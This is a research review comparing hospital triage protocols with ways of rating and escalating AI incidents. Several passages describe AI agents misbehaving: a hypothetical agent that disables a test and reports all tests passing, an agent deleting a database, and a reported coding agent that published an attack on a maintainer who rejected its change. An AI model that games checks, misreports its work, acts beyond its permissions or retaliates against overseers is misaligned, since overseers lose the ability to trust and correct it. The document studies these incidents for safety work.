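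This is by far the strongest result of the three trials, but the comparison was with usual care, so a good score based only on vital signs, displayed just as clearly, might have saved some of the same patients. Gleason, a nurse researcher, also warns that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and individual nurses, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter readings late.

### Unlisted cues or better weighting

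Judgment could improve on a protocol by weighing the listed facts better or by adding facts the protocol leaves out. In Bern, nurses' estimates did not improve a formula that used mostly the same facts. This result and the psychology studies are evidence against the idea that judgment weighs facts better. If judgment mainly supplies missing facts, it should help most where the written list is short and omits something anyone can see. The Danish scale fits that description because it ignored how the patient looked. In Bern, the list already included age, consciousness and circulation, so the nurse's impression had little to add.

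In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the value of the extra cues. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients at 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. A standard score from vital signs found 24% of the cases, and 12% of its alarms were right. A model that counted only how often nurses recorded observations found 23%, and 19% of its alarms were right. A model with both kinds of information found 28%, and 26% of its alarms were right.

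The gain over vital signs is probably smaller than it looks. The combined model used weights fitted to the data, while the standard score used fixed points and a fixed threshold, so some of the improvement may come from better weighting of the vital signs. Nurses also record more observations when a doctor orders hourly checks, and the count then partly reflects the doctor's concern. Even so, the number of charting entries, without the readings, predicted deterioration about as well as the vital signs did.

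An AI company could collect the same kind of cue. The engineer who reads the scheduling agent's odd instruction may feel that something is wrong without being able to name a broken limit. The company could let the engineer record that feeling as a fact about the case and use a written rule to set the response, such as a second review the same day. It could also count how often engineers reopen an agent's logs unprompted. It would need to check that count against later incidents before relying on it, since engineers may reopen logs simply because an agent is new.

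## Implementation studies: what changes when software applies the protocol

Ontario's emergency departments already divide triage between a person who records facts and a written rule that sets the response. Most now use eCTAS, an electronic version of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. The nurse picks the patient's main complaint from a list of about 170, and the software displays the findings that matter for that complaint, most serious first. The nurse enters the vital signs and selects the findings that apply, and the software calculates a triage level. A nurse who disagrees can raise the level and give a reason, but cannot lower it.

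*Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool* (McLeod, 2020), a doctoral thesis, explains why Ontario paid for the software. In 2010 the province's auditor general reported that nurses were undertriaging 38% of emergency patients. Nurses had been applying the guidelines from memory and experience. Nobody checked the triage levels that hospitals submitted, although the province used them to set funding.

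The software uses a fixed rule to get from findings to triage level, but choosing the findings often still takes judgment. Some of the 464 findings on its list are measurements, such as a core temperature below 32°C, and two nurses with working thermometers should enter the same answer. For others, the nurse must decide whether a feverish patient "looks unwell", whether chest pain has "cardiac features" or whether someone is "unable to cope".

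### Agreement with an auditor

To test eCTAS, an auditor sat beside triage nurses at seven departments before and after its introduction. The auditor was the province's master trainer for the Canadian scale and had 22 years of emergency nursing experience. She or he listened to each interview without questioning the patient, then chose a triage level without seeing the nurse's. The study covered 1,491 patients, about half of them before the change.

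| | Before eCTAS | With eCTAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the auditor | 75.4% | 92.7% |
| Overtriage | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Undertriage | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Median triage time | 312 seconds | 347 seconds |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. Accuracy also improved at the most important boundary, between levels 2 and 3. Among patients whom the auditor put at level 2, the share given a less urgent level by nurses fell from 18.5% before eCTAS to 2.4% with it. For whether or not a patient belongs at level 1 or 2, kappa calculated from the published counts rose from 0.76 to 0.94. Triage took 74 seconds longer at departments that had used paper and 30 seconds less at those that already had an electronic form.

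However, "error" here means a rating that differed from the auditor's, and the auditor trained nurses in the same guidelines that the software applies. The study therefore measures how faithfully nurses followed the Canadian scale and cannot reveal errors in the scale itself. The nurses knew someone was watching them, the auditor knew which of them had the software, and the study had no comparison departments without eCTAS. The auditor rated only six of the 1,491 patients as level 1, so the study provides almost no evidence about the most urgent cases.

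### What happened to the patients

McLeod also examined 354,176 adult visits to 31 departments, comparing six months with eCTAS to the same six months a year earlier. Each patient had one of 16 common complaints, such as chest pain, confusion or a seizure. Hospitals admitted about 26% of them, compared with 10.7% of all emergency patients in Ontario, so the results may not hold for milder complaints.

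| Level | Share of patients, before | With eCTAS | Admitted, before | With eCTAS | Median wait for a doctor, before | With eCTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 7 min | 9 min |
| 2 | 47.1% | 43.9% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 56 min | 56 min |
| 3 | 45.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 79 min | 76 min |
| 4 | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 75 min | 81 min |

For the group as a whole, little changed. Hospitals admitted 26.2% of patients before the software was introduced and 26.0% after, and the median wait for a doctor was 65 minutes in both periods. The share who left without being seen rose slightly, from 2.8% to 3.0%. But nurses using the software assigned nearly twice the share of patients to level 4.

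McLeod offers two explanations for the move to lower levels. Nurses may previously have rated patients by how much work they would need, which is not what the Canadian scale measures. An 85-year-old woman with several illnesses and a simple skin infection may take hours of staff time and still be able to wait safely. Or nurses may have selected too few of the listed findings, so the software calculated levels that were too low. McLeod does not know which explanation is right.

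The figures give some reason to worry about the second. If nurses had mainly moved the least ill patients out of level 2, hospitals should have admitted a larger share of those who remained, but the share fell. Some very ill patients moved up to level 1, but too few to account for the whole fall. Correcting the errors found in the audit wouldn't explain the shift either, because the audited nurses had erred upward about as often as downward, so the overall pattern would have stayed much the same. This is still weak evidence of harm, because the patients differed between the two years and admission is a poor measure of urgency.

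Another part of the thesis, on 363,214 visits to 35 departments, makes unselected findings a more plausible cause. Departments became more consistent with one another for many, but not all, of the 16 complaints. The departments furthest from the provincial pattern were also the ones where nurses selected the fewest findings. The software calculates the same level whether a nurse checked and found nothing or never checked, because both leave the box blank. An AI company's incident form would have the same problem unless it required engineers to enter an explicit "no".

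Even if many of the new level 4 ratings were wrong, the study might not have detected harm. The typical level 4 patient waited only five minutes longer than the typical level 3 patient, and before eCTAS, level 4 patients had waited slightly less. Because a patient's level hardly affected the wait, changing it could do little good or harm.

### The same software, used twice on one patient

eCTAS grew out of eTRIAGE, an earlier Canadian tool that let nurses override the calculated level in either direction. Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, report a study at a large teaching hospital. A duty nurse assessed each patient with eTRIAGE, and then a study nurse who had not seen the first result assessed the patient again with the same software. Unweighted kappa was 0.30. In a second phase, with experienced duty nurses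 who had three extra hours of training, it was 0.40.

These values are far below the 0.89 for eCTAS. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. In Ontario, the auditor heard the same interview as the nurse, so the two rated the same answers. With eTRIAGE, each nurse asked the questions separately, and even the vital signs sometimes differed. Grafstein and colleagues also reported higher agreement with another computer-linked system, and Dong and colleagues suggest this was because the second nurse watched the first.

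The records of overrides support this explanation.

| | Patients | Overrides | Level raised | Level lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty nurses | 1,068 | 24 (2.2%) | 14 | 10 |
| Study nurses | 1,068 | 97 (9.1%) | 27 | 70 |

Based on the kappa of 0.40 and the number of patients at each level, the two nurses in the second phase gave the same level to about 60% of 555 patients. They disagreed on roughly 225 patients but made only 58 overrides between them, so in at least 70% of the disagreements the software had calculated different levels for the same patient because the nurses had entered different information. Software of this kind can remove disagreement about which level follows from the information entered, but it can't ensure that nurses enter the same information.

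An AI company may be better placed than a hospital here, because software can collect some of its facts directly. In the invented case of the deleted database, the logs record which database the agent deleted from, so two engineers don't have to enter it separately. It is harder for software to collect the reason an agent disabled a test.

The abstract of the eTRIAGE study gives an override rate of about 10%, but that figure fits only the study nurses. The duty nurses, whose ratings decided where patients went, overrode the software about a quarter as often. When asked why, the study nurses suggested that their colleagues may not have wanted to spend time on an override in a crowded department. There were only two study nurses, and they may also have felt more expert with the tool. A low override rate can therefore reflect haste as well as agreement, so a company whose engineers override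 a severity tool in 2% of cases cannot conclude that the tool is right in the other 98%.

Most of the study nurses' overrides lowered the patient's urgency level, and eCTAS would have blocked these. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking them makes sense unless nearly all of them are correct. Dong and colleagues did not compare the overrides with what later happened to the patients, so we don't know how many were correct.

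### Who gets the benefit of an override

Milà and colleagues (2026) built an automated ESI from 104 keywords and a set of vital-sign limits, ran it on 1.38 million encounters and compared its levels with the nurses'. Nurses had given level 3 to roughly half of the cases the software put at level 2. Patients whom the software ranked higher were admitted more often, so the keywords and limits seem to identify some risk that the nurses' ratings missed.

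Some of those level 3 ratings may not have been undertriage. Under the ESI, the nurse judges whether chest pain is suspicious, and matching a keyword is not enough to decide that. The automatic heart-rate limit in the first version of the ESI also raised too many false alarms. But a company could write a list of 104 keywords in a week, and this one was informative enough to be worth having as a second opinion.

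Racial disparities were largest where the software calculated a low risk and nurses raised the level at their own discretion. This complicates the argument for letting staff raise a level but never lower it. The argument holds when each patient is considered alone, since an unnecessary increase usually does little harm. But because patients share a queue, if nurses raise the level more readily for one group, similar patients in another group wait longer even though nobody has lowered their level.

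Overrides that escalate a case need checking as much as overrides that downgrade it. Engineers might, for example, escalate a doubtful failure more readily when a large customer reports it. The company would see this only if it recorded who escalated each case and why, and then compared those cases with similar ones that nobody escalated.

### A model trained on nurses' records

Keywords and vital-sign limits leave out most of what a nurse writes down. KATE, a machine-learning model from the American company Mednition, used far more of the record, including terms extracted from the free text. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 729 records from two American hospitals. KATE gave the correct ESI level in 75.9% of cases, compared with 59.8% for the nurses who had seen the patients. On the boundary between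 levels 2 and 3, the figures were 80% for KATE and 41.4% for the nurses.

The test favoured KATE in several ways. Three clinicians set the correct answers from the same records KATE read, so a nurse who had rated a patient partly on appearance, without writing that down, would have counted as wrong. The clinicians dropped 71 of the original 800 records because the notes were too thin or because they could not agree, and those were probably among the hardest to rate. The clinical team had also reviewed 19,652 of KATE's training records, so the model had learned from the judgment of the people who marked it. Mednition paid for the study and employed or contracted nearly all of its authors.

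When the three clinicians rated cases alone, their answers matched the final answers they reached through discussion only 75.3% of the time on average. KATE had thus reached the level of a single expert. Much of the remaining error may come from cases where the ESI gives no clear answer.

The clinicians also reviewed training records on which an early version of KATE disagreed with the nurse, and they kept the nurse's level in 41% of them. A hospital that used that version's level in every disagreement would have replaced a correct level in at least four of every ten, by the clinicians' standard. Sending the disagreements to a third person would have been safer, though 19,652 reviews is a lot of work.

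### Language models as triagers

Large language models can read a record without a hand-built list of terms, and they can also talk to patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its triage advice with the urgency levels that three physicians had independently chosen. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases but rated 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high.

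In some cases the chatbot's explanation was better than its advice. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure. The chatbot described the danger correctly and then advised the patient to wait.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) attribute the chatbot's triage failures to the test format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. Ramaswamy's team had required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and had barred it from asking questions or using outside knowledge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran 17 scenarios on five other models, both in that format and as ordinary messages from a patient. In one comparison, three models were right in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could answer freely.

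The objection has merit, but it doesn't rule out the problem in ChatGPT Health, which was not among the five models tested. A partial replication with 17 scenarios also cannot show how the chatbot performs with real patients. The exam format is the relevant one for automated triage, because software that sorts incidents will normally require the model to pick a level from a short list. If a model can describe an emergency in words and still choose the wrong letter, the company should keep the written description and check whether it matches the level.

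Nurses have also done badly on written emergencies. The Swiss nurses who rated cases from the ESI handbook correctly rated fewer than half of those at levels 1 and 2, and the chatbot also got fewer than half of its emergencies right. The cases and scales were different, so these results can't show which did better. But they do make the chatbot's 52% undertriage rate poor evidence that a trained person would have done better on the same written cases. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test will be triage in practice, where human clinicians still have the advantage.

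In practice, people make triage decisions while facts are still arriving. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer versions have since replaced. When given a complete hospital record, the models' ratings agreed moderately well with the recorded ESI level (quadratic weighted kappas from 0.59 to 0.70). All the models did worse when given a conversation about the same patient, and they did not improve as the conversation went on.

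To find out why, the researchers altered the conversations. Removing the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed the models' answers, but removing later turns, which contain the history and vital signs, barely changed them. Yet the models could pick out the important facts in those later turns. When asked to list warning signs, Claude and GPT both identified more of them in the level 1 cases than in the level 5 cases.

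The researchers also measured the probability that four of the models gave to the correct level. They used surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

S = −ln p(correct level)

Average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82, depending on the model, between the first four turns and the end of the conversation. Since e^0.74 is about 2.1 and e^1.82 about 6.2, the evidence added in later turns reduced the typical probability of the correct level to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

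In another test, the models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a level in 50 conversations. The clinicians waited longer and reached kappas between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model reached 0.295. A language model had written the conversations from cases with a known level, so the level may be easier to recognize in them than it is with real patients. That would help explain the clinicians' very high scores, but it would make the models' low scores harder to explain.

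Switching on the models' extended reasoning slightly improved one small model but none of the others. A majority vote of all six did not help either, since the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers and mostly chose level 2 or 3. When models share the same mistakes, combining them provides little more protection than using one. Using a model also does not necessarily remove human bias. Srirag and colleagues cite 2025 work by Omar and colleagues in which language models overtriaged marginalised groups even when the clinical facts were identical.

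The weakness resembles the one that Grove and Meehl described in clinicians, and their remedy could also suit a language model. The model would extract the warning signs from a conversation or an agent's logs, and a written rule would set the level. Srirag and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which would also depend on the model reading the whole record. In the disabled-test case, the agent's report that all tests pass may appear long before the evidence against it.

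## Rating experiments on AI incidents, by people and by language models

Researchers have measured agreement among triage nurses for decades, but they have only begun to measure it among people who rate AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news stories, and to classify each incident under five schemes. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small pilot that tested whether models can do this as consistently as experts.

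### Two experts, ten incidents and eight models

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the eight models and used no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each rating. These labels served as the reference standard for the models.

| Scheme | What the rater decides | Models compared with the experts, original instructions |
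|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types | Several level or better |
| EU risk level | Which risk tier of the EU AI Act applies | Four worse than chance |
| Cause | Three points, including whether the harm was intentional | All better |
| Domain | Which of seven kinds of risk | Most about level |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower kinds | Level, or about one incident short |

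The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Before their discussion, the two experts reached a kappa of only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. Both figures use quadratic weights, which usually make agreement look higher. Canadian nurses using the ESI on written cases reached 0.89 with the same weights, though on a different mix of cases.

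Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat the experts' severity figure by the widest margins, but two of them did poorly on other measures. Gemma was one of the four models with a negative kappa on EU risk level, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2. Haiku was the least consistent of the eight models. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Haiku repeated its own rating 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

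To improve the results on EU risk level, the researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts on every scheme. But Opus 4.6 was not among the four models that had been below chance, and the pilot reports no results for those four under the new instructions.

Across all models and versions of the instructions, 57% of the wrong EU risk ratings were too low and 43% were too high. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports no strong bias in either direction, which is reasonable because all the errors come from the same ten incidents. The EU risk level is a poor guide to urgency because it depends mainly on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act even when a particular failure is trivial.

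### Are the models comparable to experts?

The MIT AI Risk Repository concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. For severity, this means the models differed from the experts' agreed labels no more than the experts had differed from each other, and the experts had differed a lot.

The comparison also favours the models. The experts' baseline is how often they agreed with each other, but the models are scored against labels the experts had corrected through discussion. Suppose two reviewers answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They agree on 58, of which 49 are right and 9 wrong. Discussion then settles 36 of the other 42 correctly, so 85 of the agreed labels are right. A model that gets only 62 right, with errors unrelated to the reviewers', would match about 58 of those labels, so it would appear to equal the reviewers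 despite making more mistakes than either. A third reviewer as good as the first two would match about 64, which is a fairer baseline.

Ten incidents are also too few to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. If a model matches the experts on seven of ten, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The 100 severity ratings come from the same ten incidents, so they carry less information than ratings of 100 different incidents would.

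The researchers also wrote the clarifications after seeing the models' mistakes on these ten incidents, then tested them on the same ten. They tried each clarification separately and all five together, which gave six chances of a lucky result. If each of the six versions were right 60% of the time in the long run, and their results were independent, at least one would have a two in three chance of scoring eight or more out of ten. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans a larger study and will hold back some incidents to check the new instructions.

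Researchers already use the tracker's severity ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), for example, analyses 44,940 of them, 30 for each incident, to measure how concentrated AI harms are. Random disagreement may partly average out over some 1,500 incidents, but that averaging doesn't help an engineer decide whether to wake a colleague about a single incident.

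The size of a harm can be uncertain even when its nature is clear. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases must come from three entries that each describe many users. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable.

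### Naming what went wrong in an agent's log

News reports leave out most technical detail, but a company that runs an agent has the full log of its messages, actions and results. Several research groups have tested whether people who read such logs agree on what went wrong.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three annotators independently label 30 failed runs using nine categories, including misreading a tool's output, inventing information and failing to follow a plan. Kappa averaged 0.89 across the three pairs of annotators. The researchers had developed the categories on runs from the same three settings, which probably made the categories easier to apply to these runs. Annotators also spent 20 minutes or more on a typical run, while the engineer with three failures in one morning has only a few minutes for each.

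Raters may need practice to reach high agreement. Three experts who labelled the failures of research agents for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.85 in their fifth round. They found it easier to judge failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report, than failures in how the agent reflected on its own work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.957 between two people who sorted 30 cases in which model judges had misjudged an agent's run, and attributes this agreement to categories defined by observable behaviour. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents working together, four experts reached a kappa of only 0.398 on a dimension called grounding.

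Raters may also agree more when they have less to read. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.84 for failure labels based on a set of extracted signals, 0.62 for labels based on the transcript alone and 0.77 for labels based on both. The signals may have directed attention to the right facts or left out the details that made a case hard. Either explanation could also apply to agreement on written triage cases.

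### Finding the step that caused the failure

Engineers fixing an agent often need to know where a run went wrong as well as how. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, an early test in which a model reads the log of a failed run by several agents and names the agent and the step responsible.

People find the task hard when runs are long. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired, in runs with a median length of 145 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they named the same responsible role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they named were more than 20 apart.

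In one of the runs, an agent planning a trip made such an error by mistaking the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the lodging total. A reader who starts from the wrong total has to trace it back through many steps that look correct.

The students' agreement with one another might suggest that software could do better than it did. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested on all 1,140 runs found the exact step in 24.1% of them and the responsible role in 51.1%. Five older methods, using the same language model, found 30% to 36% of the steps in Who&When but only 3% to 13% in the longer runs. Barke and colleagues' tool found the exact step in 36% to 83% of runs, depending on the setting, and did best where the typical run had only three steps.

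Published agreement figures can also leave out the hardest cases. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical step in two sets of runs. Their kappa was 0.91 on one set and 0.674 on the other, which had longer runs with more code. The researchers had dropped 24 of the original 110 runs from the second set because no two annotators chose the same step, and including them would have lowered the kappa further. A company cannot drop its ambiguous incidents, and those may be the ones that most need a second opinion. The same annotators reached only fair agreement on the category of error, so people do not always find the cause easier to name than the step.

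Several readers may blame the same step and still be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares the steps readers blame with the agent's probability of success at different points in the run. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software background each read 40 runs, ten of them successful. Both avoided blaming steps in the successful runs. In the failed runs, they mostly chose steps by which the chance of success had already fallen, or steps where it did not change. Claude gave exactly the same answer as GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 40 runs and as GPT-6.1 Sol on six.

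### How much the wording decides

The MIT pilot improved one model's ratings by rewriting its instructions. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) provides a stronger test of the same effect, using failures on mathematics problems. One category covered answers in which a model noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Two people who read the same answers agreed fairly well on whether this had happened (kappa 0.659). Claude Sonnet 5 barely agreed with the second person when it used the researcher's original instructions (0.147), but its agreement rose to 0.636 when it was given the people's instructions word for word.

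The order of the rules mattered too. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, but the software tested the categories in a fixed order and labelled each failure with the first match. Depending on the order, the category made up between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. The deleted database fits both "data loss" and "unauthorised action". If a company sends those categories to different teams, an arbitrary choice of order would decide which team hears about it.

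More detailed instructions do not always help. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes 14 rounds of tuning a model to label agent failures. For failures in which the agent ran out of time, the kappa against the reference labels was 0.48 with the original short text. With an elaborate instruction to put that category ahead of others, the kappa was 0 because the model never chose it.

### Severity scores for software flaws

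Security teams have long tried to rate severity with a formula. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst answers questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how far it exposes confidential data. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. As with Ontario's triage software, two analysts can reach different scores only if they answer the questions differently.

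In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each under version 3.1. As part of each rating, users had to judge Scope, which is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. They split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for all five flaws the researchers examined, and one participant compared asking ten people about it to "10 coin tosses". Users with more years of experience did no better. Those who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of users had never read it.

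Another participant wanted a low score for a minor weakness and arbitrarily chose an answer that would produce one. This was effectively an override, but nobody reading the score would know.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again. The researchers report that 68% of these users changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. A company that asks one analyst for a severity rating would therefore often get a different one if it asked the same analyst on another day.

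Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experts had already found troublesome, so CVSS ratings in general may be more consistent than in their study. But they also cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, who selected most of their flaws at random. In that study, 38% of ratings fell in a different severity class from the one in the US national database.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the version used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in which an analyst works through four decision points, including whether an attacker could automate the attack, to reach one of four recommended actions. The design resembles the ESI's.

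A decision tree also makes disagreements easier to trace, because two analysts who reach different actions can see which question they answered differently. It doesn't ensure that they give the same answers. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises SSVC because its qualitative questions can be read subjectively. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) explores having language models answer the four questions, which would save analysts' time but leave the questions just as open to interpretation.

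### What went wrong and how much it matters

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare, so the best evidence comes from raters who answered both kinds of question about the same incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, and two people independently coded a random sample of 150. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had failed. They agreed less on the yes-or-no question of whether an incident might have led to serious harm that the reports could not confirm (kappa 0.58).

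This fits the idea that people agree more on what went wrong than on how much it matters, but the gap is small and the statistics differ. The flag is only a rough measure of severity. The raters also had trouble with some questions about what went wrong, such as whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously.

Severity ratings can also be highly consistent. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed threats to a system through which AI agents make payments. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, 11 from CVSS version 4.0 and ten about agents, and the researchers calculated a severity level from each person's answers. Pairs of raters got the same level 92% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, and the levels are broad enough that raters can give different answers and still get the same one. It is still far better than the MIT experts' result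 on severity, perhaps partly because the question was broken into parts.

Concrete questions seem to help with rating both cause and severity, but a scale built on observable actions can fail to capture how those actions combine. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tests a severity scale for agents under attack. Three model judges agreed closely with the reference levels, with weighted kappas above 0.8. Yet all three gave level 4 to every case that belonged at level 6, in which one harmful action led to a worse one. They rated the worst single action and did not account for the escalation. All three made the same error, as did the 68 Swiss nurses who underrated the same patient.

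Severity often depends on facts outside the log. Wunder and colleagues left the CVSS questions about the damage a flaw could do out of their main analysis because the answers depended heavily on where the software was installed. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to answer those questions, compared with three to nine times for each question in the main analysis.

Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, and the harm came from a procedure that sent armed police before anyone checked the image. Two engineers reading the detector's log could easily agree that it had misidentified an object, but they couldn't judge the danger without knowing who would respond to the alert.

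Instructions that rate errors by type cannot supply facts about what a particular error put at risk. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a model score each error in an agent's log from 0 to 10, and lists wrong output as an example of low severity. If an agent disables a test, that could count as wrong output whether the test protected the colour of a button or customers' payments. The log shows which test the agent disabled, but to rate the failure consistently, engineers also need a record of what that test protects.

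## Stress tests of AI escalation rules against past incidents

Deciding whom to tell about an incident takes more than rating its severity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete set of escalation rules and tests them on ten past incidents. The rules determine when an incident needs an international response, which is a much higher threshold than for waking a colleague. But like an engineer on call, the assessor has to decide early, with most of the facts missing.

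The researchers started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as health and finance. They kept the eight that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and were practical to apply with limited information. They dropped the intentions of the people involved, for example, because an assessor can rarely establish them during triage.

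### The eight gates

The assessor works through the criteria as a flowchart and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means starting an international response, *alert* means sending a warning or offering support, and *discard* means taking no international action.

| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | No: discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | No: discard |
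| 3 | Does the incident meet an immediate trigger? | Yes: escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a wider pattern? | Yes: rate the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has harm in any one category reached level 4 or 5? | Yes: escalate |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders call for international coordination? | Yes: escalate, or in milder cases alert |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Yes: escalate |
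| 8 | Does a near miss or hazard reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

Gate 3 has three triggers, none of which requires harm to have occurred. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) when nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is a lack of confirmation that a developer can correct or shut down its system.

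Gate 5 uses the MIT AI Risk Repository's five-level severity scale. In the scale's pilot, the two experts' ratings agreed poorly. Levels are not added across categories, so an incident rated level 3 in several categories still passes without escalation.

A wrong "no" at gate 1 or 2 ends the assessment, but a later gate can make up for a wrong "no" at gate 3, 5 or 6. Suppose an assessor answers each of the first two gates correctly for 95% of serious incidents, and each of the four gates that can escalate (3, 5, 6 and 7) catches half of those that reach it. If the errors are independent, 0.95², or 90%, of serious incidents pass the first two gates, and at least one of the other four catches 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of those. Overall, the assessor escalates about 85% of serious incidents. But if each of the four gates also wrongly escalates 5% of minor incidents, together they escalate 1 − 0.95⁴,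 or 19%, of them. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an assessor who underrates the harm at gate 5 will probably underrate it again at gate 7.

### A coding agent that attacked a maintainer

One of the ten incidents was a failure of an AI agent. In February 2026, a coding agent using the name "MJ Rathbun" proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. One of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". The agent's operator and underlying model remained unidentified.

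Gomez and colleagues were highly confident that an AI system had acted autonomously, so the incident passed gates 1 and 2. They found no immediate trigger at gate 3, reasoning that the agent had stayed within its execution environment and that the developer could still intervene. They found no earlier pattern at gate 4. At gate 5, they counted the damage to the maintainer's reputation but rated it level 2 or 3 because it affected one person. Gates 6 and 7 did not apply because the harm was not spreading across borders and had no lasting consequences in other countries. At gate 8, they judged that retaliation against human oversight could reach level 4 or 5 if it happened across many agents, and the outcome was an alert.

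Two of these answers could have gone the other way. At gate 3, the assessor decides whether the developer lacks *confirmed* ability to intervene. The model was unidentified, so it is hard to see who could have confirmed it, and an assessor who took the wording literally would have escalated at once. At gate 8, the assessor first decides whether there was a "closely averted incident" that would otherwise have reached level 4 or 5. Nobody averted the blog post, and the severe harm was a projection about other agents, so an assessor reading literally could answer no and discard the incident.

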